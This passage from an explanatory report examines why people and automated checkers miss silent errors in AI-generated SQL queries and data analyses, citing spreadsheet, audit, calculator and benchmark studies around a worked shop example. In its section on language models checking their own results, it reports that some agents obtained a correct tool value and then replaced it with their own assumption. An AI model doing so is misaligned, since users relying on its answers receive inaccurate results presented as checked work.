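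The task instructions included a hint with the condition `LIKE 'Adam'`, without percent signs, so participants could have noticed that the query didn't match it. All the other questions also came with hints that named the right columns and operations, which left little room for misunderstanding the population or the definition of a measure. Such misunderstandings would probably be more common with open questions at work.

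Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Four of the people with the AI tool talked clearly enough during their sessions for the researchers to analyse what they said. On tasks where these four expressed satisfaction at some point, ten of 23 final answers were wrong. Confusion was more informative. They solved 31% of the tasks on which they voiced confusion and 67% of the others. For people who wrote queries by hand, the figures were 57% and 88%. A team may therefore have better reason to recheck an analysis that the colleague presenting it found confusing than to stop checking one that the colleague says looks good.

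### Who has faced which errors

The four studies give no figures for fan-out and only one set for joins, which comes from people who were repairing queries. A dash means the study reports no separate result for that error.

| Error | Ning and colleagues: mixed SQL skills | Gu and colleagues: professional analysts | Ipeirotis and Zheng: SQL users | Virk and Liu: business users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
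| Join, including the key | 40% or 48% repaired | – | – | – |
| Fan-out | – | – | – | – |
| Filter | 46% or 56% repaired | Possible problem noticed in 8 of 8 reviews | 4 of 10 submitted the faulty "Adam" filter | – |
| Grain | 30% or 55% repaired (`GROUP BY`) | Possible problem noticed in 5 of 10 reviews | – | – |
| Population | – | Possible problem noticed in 4 of 5 reviews, alongside a filter error | – | – |
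| Wrong total for a percentage | – | Possible problem noticed in 2 of 5 reviews | – | – |
| Variables left out of a model | – | – | – | Found by 0 of 10 |
| One price tested instead of a range | – | – | – | Found by 5 of 10, 8 of 9 or 4 of 9, depending on the format |

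## Evidence from spreadsheets, query benchmarks and automated reviewers

The experiments with AI-written analyses provide little evidence about omitted steps, apart from the holidays and advertising effects that Virk and Liu's business users overlooked. More evidence comes from three related settings: people checking spreadsheets, experts checking the reference queries in public test sets, and language models checking scientific papers.

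### One wrong number from two queries

Suppose the shop's retail customers also cancelled 120 orders in 2025, averaging 60 euros. Two different mistakes would let these orders into the average:

```sql
-- Wrong step
WHERE orders.status IN ('completed', 'cancelled')
  AND customers.type = 'retail'
  AND orders.order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'

-- Missing step
WHERE customers.type = 'retail'
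  AND orders.order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
```

If orders can only be completed or cancelled, both queries average the same 1,120 orders and return 57,200/1,120, or 51.07 euros, so the owner can't tell them apart by the result. The first query contains the word "cancelled", which she can object to even if she hadn't thought about cancellations before. Every condition in the second query is correct, so she can read it line by line and find nothing wrong unless she thinks of the order status herself.

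If missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones, reviewers should accept a query with a missing step more often than an otherwise similar query with a wrong step. Reviewers saw no such pair in the studies described here. The errors compared in those studies also differ in other ways, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Typing errors, formula errors and omissions

*Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) divides spreadsheet errors into omissions, mechanical errors (slips such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell) and logic errors (wrong formulas).

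In one study, 72 business students calculated a bid for building a wall. The instructions said that a crew of two would work three eight-hour days, at 10 dollars an hour per person plus 20% for benefits. The students made 30 errors, of which 17 were omissions, and in 11 of those the student forgot the second worker. Leaving out that worker halves the labour cost from 576 to 288 dollars and lowers the bid for a brick wall from 1,373 to 998 dollars. Every formula in such a spreadsheet can be correct, and 998 dollars is a believable price.

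Nineteen students whose spreadsheets had errors then checked their own work, and only three corrected it. Panko doesn't report which types of error they fixed. Someone who misread the task may misread it again when checking. This is less of a problem for a reviewer who didn't do the analysis.

Panko's later work repeats that people rarely detect omissions, but it gives few figures. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) calls the detection rate for omissions "very low" without giving a number. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), detection rates reach nearly 90% only for typing or pointing errors in short formulas, and inspectors find far fewer logic errors and omissions. These findings come from an experiment in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), in which 60 students working alone found 63% of eight planted errors. With only eight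 errors, each class can have contained only a few.

Part of the claim goes back to Allwood's 1984 study of people solving statistics problems. The participants seldom left something out, but when they did, they tended to miss it in their checks, so omissions made up a disproportionate share of the final errors. Like Panko's students, they were checking their own work.

The clearest rates by class come from two experiments with nearly the same spreadsheet, which covered a company's payroll, office costs and projected expenses. Howe and Simkin gave it to 228 students in 2006. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, gave their version to 34 students and 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and compared the results:

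| Type of error | Example | Howe and Simkin: found by students | Bishop and McDaid: corrected by students | Bishop and McDaid: corrected by professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | A number stored as text | 72% | 63% | 68% |
| Formula | A sum over the wrong range | 54% | 63% | 79% |
| Rule violation | Overtime pay for someone who isn't eligible | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Clerical | A misspelt label | 66% | 11% | 17% |

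Howe and Simkin's students found formula errors less often than data-entry errors, as Panko's account would predict. Bishop and McDaid's students corrected both equally often, and the professionals did better on formulas. These experiments therefore don't support a general rule that data-entry errors are easier to find.

How many clerical errors reviewers catch depends heavily on what they are looking for. Howe and Simkin told their students that the spreadsheet might contain spelling mistakes, and the students caught 66% of the clerical errors. Most of Bishop and McDaid's professionals considered such mistakes irrelevant, and the group caught only 11%. Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet had four clerical errors, compared with ten in Howe and Simkin's, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

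Neither experiment has a separate rate for omissions. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) classes them as rule violations, along with many other errors. The overtime example resembles a query that selects the wrong population, because the calculation includes someone who shouldn't qualify. Professionals corrected 85% of the rule violations, but they had an instruction sheet that stated which employees could receive overtime. The shop's owner has no such sheet for her query unless somebody writes one.

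### Natural errors and a counterexample

Errors that researchers plant may be easier to find than those people make by accident. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets that students had built for a class. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it had any errors, and together they found 54 of the 97 errors (56%).

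Aurigemma and Panko separated planning errors, where the spreadsheet's builder intended the wrong calculation, from execution errors, where the builder entered the right calculation incorrectly. In the shop, misunderstanding "retail customers" would be a planning error, and misspelling "completed" would be an execution error. Inspectors found 39 of 81 planning errors (48%) and 11 of 16 execution errors (69%). Aurigemma and Panko explain that planning errors happen in the builder's head and may leave no trace in the spreadsheet.

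This is the best evidence from spreadsheets that misunderstandings are harder to find than slips, but it is weak. With only 16 execution errors, chance could produce a gap of this size. The reported counts are also slightly inconsistent. The two classes include all 97 errors, although the paper says that four didn't clearly belong to either class. They also account for only 50 of the 54 detections.

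The same paper reports a result that contradicts the idea that omissions are the hardest to find. Anderson, in a 2004 thesis, planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 65 people with an average of almost seven years' experience. They found 37% of the errors on average. Some of the individual results were:

| Planted error | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| A variable left out | 58% |
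| A wrong range | 57% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% |
| Values added that shouldn't be | 17% |
| A number stored as text | 15% |
| An error in `VLOOKUP` | 6% |

Of the 15 errors, participants found the omitted variable most often and the typing error in the data much less often. Each row describes a single error, though, and similar errors can have very different detection rates. For example, participants found one `COUNTIF` error 8% of the time and another 51% of the time. (`COUNTIF` counts the cells that meet a condition.)

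`VLOOKUP` fetches a value from another table by matching a key, much as a join does. The 6% detection rate is consistent with the suspicion that reviewers find joins hard to check, but it comes from a single error, which isn't enough evidence to establish this.

### What carries over from spreadsheets

Panko reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments. Participants knew they were looking for errors, as in most of the experiments with AI-written analyses, and they could also click on every cell, so ordinary users of an AI system probably catch a smaller share of errors.

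Seeing the formulas may help reviewers less than one would expect. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) asked 113 business students to find eight errors. According to *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), the students found about half, and those who could refer to the formulas found no more than those who saw only numbers. An earlier experiment led by Galletta, with 30 accountants and 30 business students, distinguished errors in accounting knowledge from errors in using the spreadsheet program. Powell and colleagues report an overall detection rate of about 55% but no separate rate for either type.

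Inspecting more of a spreadsheet seems to help people correct errors. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, differences in how many cells people inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Reading more of a query should also help reviewers find wrong steps, since a reviewer who reads every line will see them. It is less clear whether this helps them notice a missing filter, which has no line to read.

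One formula in that experiment contained two errors. It took its value from the wrong cell and multiplied it by four, although the right cell already held a yearly figure. Five of the 13 professionals fixed the formula, and six noticed a problem but repaired it incorrectly. Four of those six pointed the formula to the right cell but kept the multiplication, which left the yearly cost four times too high. A reviewer who finds a wrong filter in a query could likewise stop before noticing that another is missing.

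Practice may help reviewers find omissions in particular. Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001) found in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* that detection depended on the type of error, how prominent it was and previous practice. Powell and colleagues add that practice improved detection of logic errors and omissions more than detection of mechanical errors.

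### Faulty queries that survived a review

The reference queries in BIRD are more like AI-written analyses than spreadsheets are. They run and return normal-looking results. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 of the 1,534 tasks in BIRD's development set. Two doctoral students judged each task independently, and two professors settled their disagreements. Together they found 68 faulty tasks.

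BIRD's maintainers had released an updated version in November 2025, after a review by five doctoral students and engineers from industry. The update left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks (69%) unchanged. The 69% isn't a miss rate, because the maintainers drew on feedback from users and may not have examined every task with equal care. Some tasks may also have been ambiguous enough that the maintainers saw no need to change them.

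Zhou and colleagues don't break the 47 survivors down by type. They did classify a larger set of 166 faulty tasks, which combines the 68 with errors that the maintainers had corrected. The last column shows how many of them SALUS, their automated checker, detected:

| Type of fault | Example | Tasks | Detected by SALUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect SQL | Returns one account when several qualify | 134 | 127 |
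| Ambiguous question | "Average score" could mean one school's score or the average for a district | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong assumption about the subject | Expects one superhero of a given height when there are several | 8 | 6 |
| Inconsistent data | Two tables list different numbers of posts | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong hint | Names the wrong racing driver | 3 | 3 |

According to the paper, the surviving errors are concentrated in incorrect SQL and in types that require deeper reasoning, because maintainers catch obvious mistakes first. That is plausible, but these figures don't test it. Incorrect SQL makes up 81% of the set, so most survivors would be of that type even if the maintainers had missed every type equally often. Zhou and colleagues added 109 tasks because the maintainers had rewritten the SQL, which raises the share further.

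Correcting 71 of the 166 tasks involved changing `LIMIT`, which caps the number of rows, or `DISTINCT`, which removes repeated rows. A missing `DISTINCT` is an omission, while an unnecessary `LIMIT 1` is a wrong step that hides ties. A query with either error can still return the right answer on the current data. The paper doesn't separate missing keywords from unnecessary ones, so it doesn't show which kind the maintainers overlooked more often.

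Errors can also go undetected because of what a check leaves out. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, estimate from an expert audit that 17.5% of the 508 questions in Spider-Realistic, another test set, have a defective reference query. They note that the original scoring method for Spider, the test set Spider-Realistic derives from, ignored the values in filters. A query with the wrong capitalisation in a filter value could therefore return no rows and still pass.

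### Errors that no automated reviewer found

SALUS has four language models write their own queries and looks for disagreements with the reference query. It detected 154 of the 166 faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 15 of 132 correct ones. It did worst on inconsistent data, where the models had all queried the same flawed tables and often agreed with the reference. Only seven tasks were in this category, but the explanation would also apply to people, since two analysts who don't know that a table is incomplete can agree on the same wrong number.

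In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) looked at omissions more directly by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering sentences and others by deleting them. The models found nearly all the errors in his first attempt, so he had to delete text to make them hard enough to find. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs, and another the explanation of how researchers had calculated a study's main measure.

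He then gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those with favorable results.

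The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 100 errors were omissions, which the paper doesn't report. If omissions were no harder to find than other errors, the chance that all seven undetected errors would be omissions is less than 1% if omissions made up half of the total, and about 20% if they made up 80%.

Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, but nobody checked whether the other comments described real problems. A system that comments on everything will find more planted errors, but its user has to read all the comments. Litvak also used a language model to determine which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of the results.

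The result applies only partly to human reviewers. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document. A person could find the deletions by comparing the two, so some of the difficulty may be specific to language models. But the models in Litvak's test, like the shop's owner, had only the version with the gap, so the models had to know what a complete paper contains to notice it.

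### When a missing filter can be found

The condition missing from the owner's query is in her own question, which asked for the average value of a completed order. If she checks each word of the question against the code, she will find conditions for "retail" and "2025" but none for "completed". The question lets her check for the omission, much as the overtime rules did for the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study. This works only if she makes the comparison deliberately. Panko's written instructions also mentioned the two-person crew, and students still left it out.

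If she had asked for "the average retail order in 2025", the query with no status condition would match every word of her question. To reject it, she would have to know that cancelled orders stay in the table and decide that they shouldn't count. Jin and colleagues found a condition of this kind, `rtype = 'S'`, missing from queries about California schools.

If the tool also showed the number of orders by status, the owner would see 1,000 completed and 120 cancelled orders. She could then object to the cancelled orders even if she hadn't thought of them before, as Gu and colleagues' analysts did with the missing Nivea Men products.

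## Why plausible numbers pass review

If the shop's tool reports an average order of 5,000 euros, the owner will look for a mistake. If it reports 55 euros instead of 50, she probably won't. Cases like these suggest an explanation for why silent errors get past reviewers, which has four premises:

1. Reviewers search closely for errors mainly after something looks odd.
2. A result looks odd when it falls outside the reviewer's plausible range, the span of values she would accept without looking further.
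3. That range is often wider than the change an error makes to the result.
4. A silent error leaves no other obvious sign.

If all of this is true, most silent errors will pass review. But each premise contains an inexact word such as "mainly", "often" or "obvious", so how many errors pass depends on how true each premise is.

### A model of the plausible range

Suppose some reviewers who know the shop a little guess its average order value before they see the reported answer. Their guesses follow a normal distribution around the true value of 50 euros, with a standard deviation of 10 euros, so about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. A reviewer objects if the reported answer is more than 20 euros from her guess.

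If an error changes the answer by $d$ euros, the guesses have standard deviation $\sigma$, and reviewers object to differences above $t$, the share who object is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d-t}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\left(\frac{-d-t}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For the 55 euros calculated from the parcels table, $d$ is 5, and the formula gives $\Phi(-1.5) + \Phi(-2.5)$, so about 7% of reviewers object. Because some reviewers guess badly, 5% object even to the correct answer.

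The last column below is for reviewers who know the shop well. Their guesses have a standard deviation of 3 euros, and they object to differences above 6 euros.

| Reported average (euros) | What went wrong | Objections from reviewers who know the shop slightly | Objections from reviewers who know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.00 | Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| 50.91 | Refunded orders included | 5% | 6% |
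| 46.47 | Customers matched by email | 6% | 21% |
| 55.00 | Orders repeated for each parcel | 7% | 37% |
| 43.57 | Average of customers' averages | 9% | 56% |
| 57.14 | Wholesale orders included | 10% | 65% |
| 5,000 | Cents read as euros | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The spreads and thresholds are invented, so the percentages aren't estimates of real miss rates. They do show that knowing the business helps a lot with some silent errors and hardly at all with others. The threshold is the error size at which half of a group's reviewers object, 20 euros in one group and 6 euros in the other. No realistic amount of experience would make 50.91 euros look wrong.

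Being stricter doesn't make up for a vague expectation. If the reviewers who know the shop only slightly questioned every answer more than 5 euros from the one they expected, 66% of them would question the answer of 55 euros, but 62% would also question the correct answer. That may be why the analysts in Gu and colleagues' study suspected analyses with the wrong grain about as often as correct ones, although there were so few reviews that the pattern could be chance.

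In the model, looking about right is also weak evidence that a number is correct. Suppose one in five of the tool's answers has the parcel error and the rest are correct. When a reviewer who knows the shop slightly accepts an answer, the chance that it is wrong falls from 20% to 19.5%. If the reviewer knows the shop well, it falls to 14%.

The assumption that reviewers' guesses centre on the true value is generous to them. An owner who mostly remembers large orders might expect 55 euros. If her guesses centred on 55 with a standard deviation of 3, she would accept 55 euros, the wrong answer, 95% of the time and object to the correct answer 37% of the time.

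### Measuring plausibility apart from detection

The claim that reviewers miss silent errors is partly true by definition, since a silent error is one that leaves a normal-looking result. If researchers call a result normal-looking because reviewers accepted it, no experiment could prove the claim wrong. A fair test must measure how plausible a result is before anyone reviews it, for example by asking one group what results they expect and having another group review the wrong results. None of the four experiments with AI-written queries and analyses did this.

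An experiment with calculators comes closer, because the researchers set the size of each error themselves. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, had students solve problems with an on-screen calculator that gave wrong answers to some of them. They counted a student as suspicious if she typed the calculation again or entered the right answer instead of the displayed one. In one study the wrong answers were 15% too high, and in another, with different students, they were 120% too high:

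| Problem | Correct answer | Suspicious when 15% too high | Suspicious when 120% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942 | 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| The price of one credit hour, if 12 cost 6,766 dollars | 563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) |

The shop's silent errors change the average by at most 14%, so they are close in size to the errors that most students accepted. In small pilot tests, LaCour and colleagues also tried errors of 30%, 60% and 90%. Only the 120% error raised suspicion substantially.

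Half of the students saw bare sums, such as "1,994 minus 1,942", instead of questions about a grandmother or tuition fees. When the researchers compared their studies, the larger error clearly raised suspicion only among students whose questions had a real setting. An answer of 114 stands out less in a bare subtraction than as the age of someone born 52 years earlier. This supports the idea that a result looks odd because of what the reviewer knows about the quantity. Students with better number skills were also more suspicious in all three studies.

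Even impossible numbers can pass review. The calculator gave 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9, but the product of two positive numbers below 1 can't be above 1. Only 26 of the 99 students who used the calculator for this problem were suspicious. Reviewers therefore miss some errors because they don't compare the result with what they know, even when that knowledge would rule it out.

These students were solving problems, not reviewing work, and nobody told them to look for faults. Calculators also usually deserve trust, and people who have heard that AI systems make mistakes may be more careful. But motivation alone doesn't seem to explain the results. In the third study, students who had a chance to win a gift card scored higher on tests of number skills but were no more suspicious.

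Even small differences in plausibility affect people who are checking an answer. *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties* reports a mental arithmetic experiment in which participants rejected wrong products more accurately when these were far from the correct one. They also rejected them faster, in an average of 583 milliseconds, compared with 606 for wrong products closer to the correct one.

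### When people start to search

Several descriptions of expert work agree that experts investigate when a result surprises them. *Inside Out* (2025), a paper on making analysts' assumptions explicit, says that experienced analysts check their assumptions when results differ from what they expected. *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020) lists how to follow up on an anomaly among the decisions experts make, and adds that they must first notice the anomaly. Neither passage measures how often experts investigate when nothing looks wrong.

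*Perspective on Data Science* (2021) advises data scientists to question expected results as carefully as unexpected ones. It also notes that deciding which results are expected is a matter of judgment and changes with experience. A reviewer's plausible range is therefore less fixed than the model's 20 euros, and she may accept a number in her first month that she would question a year later.

In actual reviews, the analysts Gu and colleagues studied usually read the procedure first. The claim that reviewers look at the method only after an odd result is therefore too strong, at least for people who know that an analysis may be wrong. But someone can read a procedure to understand it without looking for faults, as the program manager in that study did.

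Auditing offers a more direct test, because auditors compare figures with expectations as part of their job. In an analytical procedure, they estimate what a figure in a company's accounts should be and investigate if the reported figure differs too much. The quality of this check depends on the estimate. A rough estimate based on a whole year's total can match a wrong figure by accident.

Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, tested whether auditors take the weakness of a rough check into account. They gave practising auditors a rough check of a company's reported interest revenue, a figure that was materially wrong. The check showed a significant difference to some auditors but not to others. It was equally weak in both cases, but the auditors who saw no significant difference rated it as stronger evidence.

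All the auditors then did a more detailed check, which revealed the error. Those who had seen no difference at first lowered their rating of the rough check to about the other group's level, which didn't change. They evidently knew enough to recognise a weak check but hadn't applied that knowledge while the result looked fine. In a second experiment, experienced auditors rated the rough check lower if they had to describe its weaknesses before calculating the result. The same request did not affect students' ratings.

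A match may have been welcome as well as expected. Glover and colleagues asked 68 other auditors which outcome they would rather see, and 56 chose no significant difference, which can mean less work. Auditors also have good reason to expect a match, because they find few material errors in practice. The experiment can't separate these two influences. That would require a surprising but welcome result, such as a campaign that seems to have doubled sales. By this section's argument, a marketing manager would investigate such a result because it is surprising. But if people go easier on results they want, she might accept it, and the plausible range would then be wider on the welcome side.

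### How precise experts' expectations are

Under the model's assumptions, people who know a business well consider a narrower range of numbers plausible. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, give figures for one group of experts, 59 senior auditors from a large firm who had about four years' experience on average. The client in their case reported a gross profit of $20.03 million, which was $1 million too high.

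Every auditor received three years of audited accounts and had to estimate the current year's profit. One group also had the client's figures for the current year, while the other saw them only after making an estimate.

| | Saw the client's figure first | Made an estimate first |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 31 | 28 |
| Average estimate (million dollars) | 19.74 | 18.09 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates (million dollars) | 1.18 | 0.70 |
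| Average rating of the client's figure (10 = reasonably stated) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Chose the correct cause of the change in profit | 4 (13%) | 15 (54%) |

Among the auditors who made an estimate first, the standard deviation was about 4% of the average. That corresponds to 2 euros in the shop, less than the model's 3 euros for people who know the shop well. Experts with good records can therefore have ranges narrow enough to expose a 10% error.

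Although the range was narrow, the average estimate was 5% below the correct profit of about 19.03 million dollars. The past accounts suggested lower growth than the company actually had, so auditors who extrapolated from them tended to estimate too low. Many would have found even the correct figure too high. Reviewers who only compare a figure with their expectations can't distinguish an error from a real change in the business.

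Experts may also misjudge how reliable their expectations are. *Auditors' Assessment and Incorporation of Expectation Precision in Evidential Analytical Procedures* (McDaniel and Simmons, 2007) found that auditors considered how detailed their information was when an account was predictable, but not when it was less predictable.

The larger problem is that people reviewing an AI-generated analysis usually see the answer before they have made their own estimate. In the audit experiment, seeing the client's figure first moved the average estimate 85% of the way towards it. Suppose the shift in the shop example is smaller, and each reviewer's guess moves halfway towards the reported answer. A reviewer who objects to differences of more than 6 euros would then object only if her original guess was more than 12 euros away. Among reviewers who know the shop well, the share who object to the wrong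 answer of 57.14 euros would fall from 65% to 5%, because they would no longer have an independent figure to compare it with.

Seeing the client's figure first also affected how the auditors investigated. In the case, a manager told all the auditors in a note that the change in profit was significant and asked them to look into it. They then received five possible causes and evidence about each. Auditors who had seen the figure first preferred innocent explanations, such as a shift towards more profitable products. Only 13% chose the correct cause, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Six of them had ranked the decisive evidence as most relevant, but only two of those six drew the right conclusion from it, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group.

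So a reviewer can accept a plausible but wrong number even after something has prompted her to search, a case the four premises don't cover. The experiment measured diagnosis after auditors had been asked to investigate, so it can't show how many of them would have investigated unprompted.

### Language models that check their own results

Language models, like human reviewers, miss plausible errors. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent language models as agents for online shopping services. Each agent had to finish a task from a record of the work so far. The researchers prepared three versions of each of 167 records: one with the correct result from a software tool, one with a plausible but wrong result, and one with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a missing value.

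In one example, a user mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions digital tokens for fans. The tool should label the user's interest "local sports", but it returns "blockchain". Because "blockchain" is a valid label, nothing signals a failure.

| Tool result | Agents noticed a problem | Agents completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 72–83% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21–34% | 28–40% |
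| Explicit failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |

The ranges cover the ten models, all of which noticed explicit failures more often than plausible wrong values. Zhang and colleagues decided which values were plausible before they ran the agents, so the result isn't true by definition. Another language model judged whether an agent had noticed a problem, which required both identifying it and acting on it. The figures may therefore understate how many problems the agents recognised.

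Agents noticed 34% of the numbers that the researchers had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of the categories replaced with a broader or narrower one. The 10% comes from just 17 cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context. To doubt "blockchain", for example, the agent has to recall what the user watches.

A second experiment, in *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), is closer to the shop's case because its agents answered questions about tables of data. For instance, when an agent asked which store had the highest revenue, the tool returned the right amount with the wrong store's name. This result would pass a check that the amount is positive and of a reasonable size. Across 118 tasks and three agent programs using GPT, such errors reduced the share of correct answers from 92–99% to 59–67%.

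The two experiments had conflicting results on which errors are harder for models to notice. Tao and Yin counted how often an agent adopted a wrong result without questioning or checking it. In four of six set-ups, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this more often with numerical errors than with errors in labels or meanings. The results aren't strictly comparable, because Tao and Yin's numerical errors included some swapped names and their measure differs from that of Zhang and colleagues. Still, the results don't support a general claim that wrong numbers are easier to notice than wrong categories.

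Telling a model to be suspicious has limited benefit. Zhang and colleagues told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and consider whether it needed checking, so the models didn't have to notice something odd first. All three noticed more errors and repeated more tool calls, but success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before. Some agents obtained the right value and then replaced it with an assumption.

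Both experiments test how agents treat results they receive partway through their own work. A model reviewing another model's finished analysis might behave differently, especially if it has the code.

### Programs that examine every value

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) studies automated checks on databases of material properties that software extracts from published papers. The programs test each value against physical limits and known equations, and compare it with other papers and with a prediction based on similar materials. They check every value, whether or not it looks odd, so limited attention isn't a problem for them.

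To measure how many errors the programs find, the researchers built an artificial database of about 1,300 records and made 15% of them wrong. Together the checks found 81% of the errors:

| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit or scale | 100% |
| Swapped label or lost measurement condition | 96–98% |
| Wrong value copied from paper to paper | 78% |
| Invented value | 68% |
| Misread digit | 57% |
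| Value taken from another, often similar, material | 55% |

The errors hardest to catch were those that left a plausible value. When a material is listed with another material's value, the value is real but matched to the wrong material, much like an order listed with another customer's address.

One of the checks tested whether each value fell within a fixed range of plausible values. Used alone, it found only 38% of the unit errors, because the others stayed within the range. A range wide enough to include every real material also includes many wrong values.

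Programs that check every value still miss many plausible errors, so a reviewer who studied every number would also miss some if she had nothing else to judge them by. Reviewers miss even more because they tend to search for errors only after a number surprises them.

Searching where something looks odd is also efficient. When Manoj and colleagues ranked the records by how suspicious they looked, the top 10% contained 64% of the errors, while a random 10% would have contained about 10%. A reviewer who works this way finds many errors quickly, and most of those that remain look plausible.

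The percentages depend on the mix of errors the researchers chose, and the researchers warn against applying these percentages to real databases. They also checked 112 real values that their extraction system had accepted from three papers, and found that 30 were defective. Simple checks that needed no reference data caught 21 of the 30. The other nine included correct numbers under a label that was allowed but wrong. The three papers were unusually difficult, so the share of defective values is probably higher than it would be in typical papers.

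The same work shows that other values in a record can reveal an error in a plausible number. In the artificial database, 40% of the records included two other quantities whose product had to equal the main value. Checking that relation caught 82% of the errors in those records, including values that looked normal by themselves.

Similarly, the shop's average order value multiplied by the number of orders must equal total sales. But if the owner takes all three figures from the query that repeats orders, they still agree, because 55 times 1,200 is 66,000. The error shows up only when she compares one of them with a figure that the faulty join didn't affect, such as the 1,000 orders in her own records.

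## Which checks expose which errors

A trusted count of orders exposes the repeated parcels, but other silent errors need other comparisons, and no single check exposes them all.

### Six checks on the shop's seven errors

Suppose the 50 web orders were the only wholesale orders in 2025. The shop then has 1,050 completed orders for that year, and 1,000 of them are retail. The table lists seven faulty queries from the earlier examples. "Yes" means the check would expose the error if the query had no other errors.

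| Error | Unique keys | Rows before and after the join | Sales total | List of values | Rows kept at each step | Written unit and population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches customers by email | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Repeats orders for each parcel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Averages customers' averages | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps refunded orders | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
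| Misses the spelling "complete" | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Filters on the web shop instead of customer type | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has no condition on status | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A join can repeat an order only if the other table has several rows with the same key. This query looks for such keys:

```sql
SELECT order_id, COUNT(*)
FROM parcels
GROUP BY order_id
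HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

A check for duplicate join keys finds the 200 orders that went out in two parcels. It finds nothing wrong with the email join if every customer has a different email address. Counting rows before and after that join exposes the error, because 1,050 orders go in and only 900 come out. Counting distinct orders also helps, since a join that drops one order and repeats another leaves the number of rows unchanged.

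Neither check helps if the query matches the shop's customer 17 to the delivery company's unrelated customer 17. Every key is still unique, and every order still has one match. To expose this error, the owner has to compare a customer detail that both tables record, such as a name or postcode.

To check the sales total, she adds up the rows that the query averages and compares the sum with the 50,000 euros of retail sales in her accounts. Six of the seven queries fail this check. The seventh, which averages customers' averages, passes because it uses the right orders, though it weights them wrongly.

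The accounts have to define sales the same way the question does. If they don't separate retail from wholesale, they show 60,000 euros. The query that filters on the web shop also totals 60,000 euros, so it would pass and the correct query would fail.

Two errors can also nearly cancel out in a total. A query that matches customers by email and filters on the web shop omits 10,500 euros of retail orders and wrongly includes 10,000 euros of wholesale orders. Its total of 49,500 euros is only 1% too low. But the query counts 900 orders, so its average order value is 55 euros, which is 10% too high.

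A full list of the values in the status column shows both "complete" and "completed", and both "refund" and "refunded", but someone still has to work out what each value means. For the sales channel, the list contains only "retail" and "trade", which makes the wrong filter look right. A tool that lists values only for the columns a query filters on won't list the statuses if the status filter is missing.

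Counting the rows kept at each step shows that the web-shop filter keeps all 1,050 completed orders, even though it was meant to remove wholesale customers. It also shows that 1,000 orders drop to 400 rows before the final average. The counts help less when a filter removes a believable number of rows. If the status filter misses 200 orders with the new spelling, an owner who doesn't know how many orders customers cancelled may not notice anything wrong.

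The owner can compare her question with a written statement of the unit and population, such as "one row per customer" or "orders placed through the web shop". The statement has to describe the code, because a model that only repeats her question will write "completed orders" above a query that doesn't filter by status. Even a statement that describes what the code is intended to do doesn't expose the refunded orders, which the code was supposed to exclude but didn't.

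### Checks inside an agent

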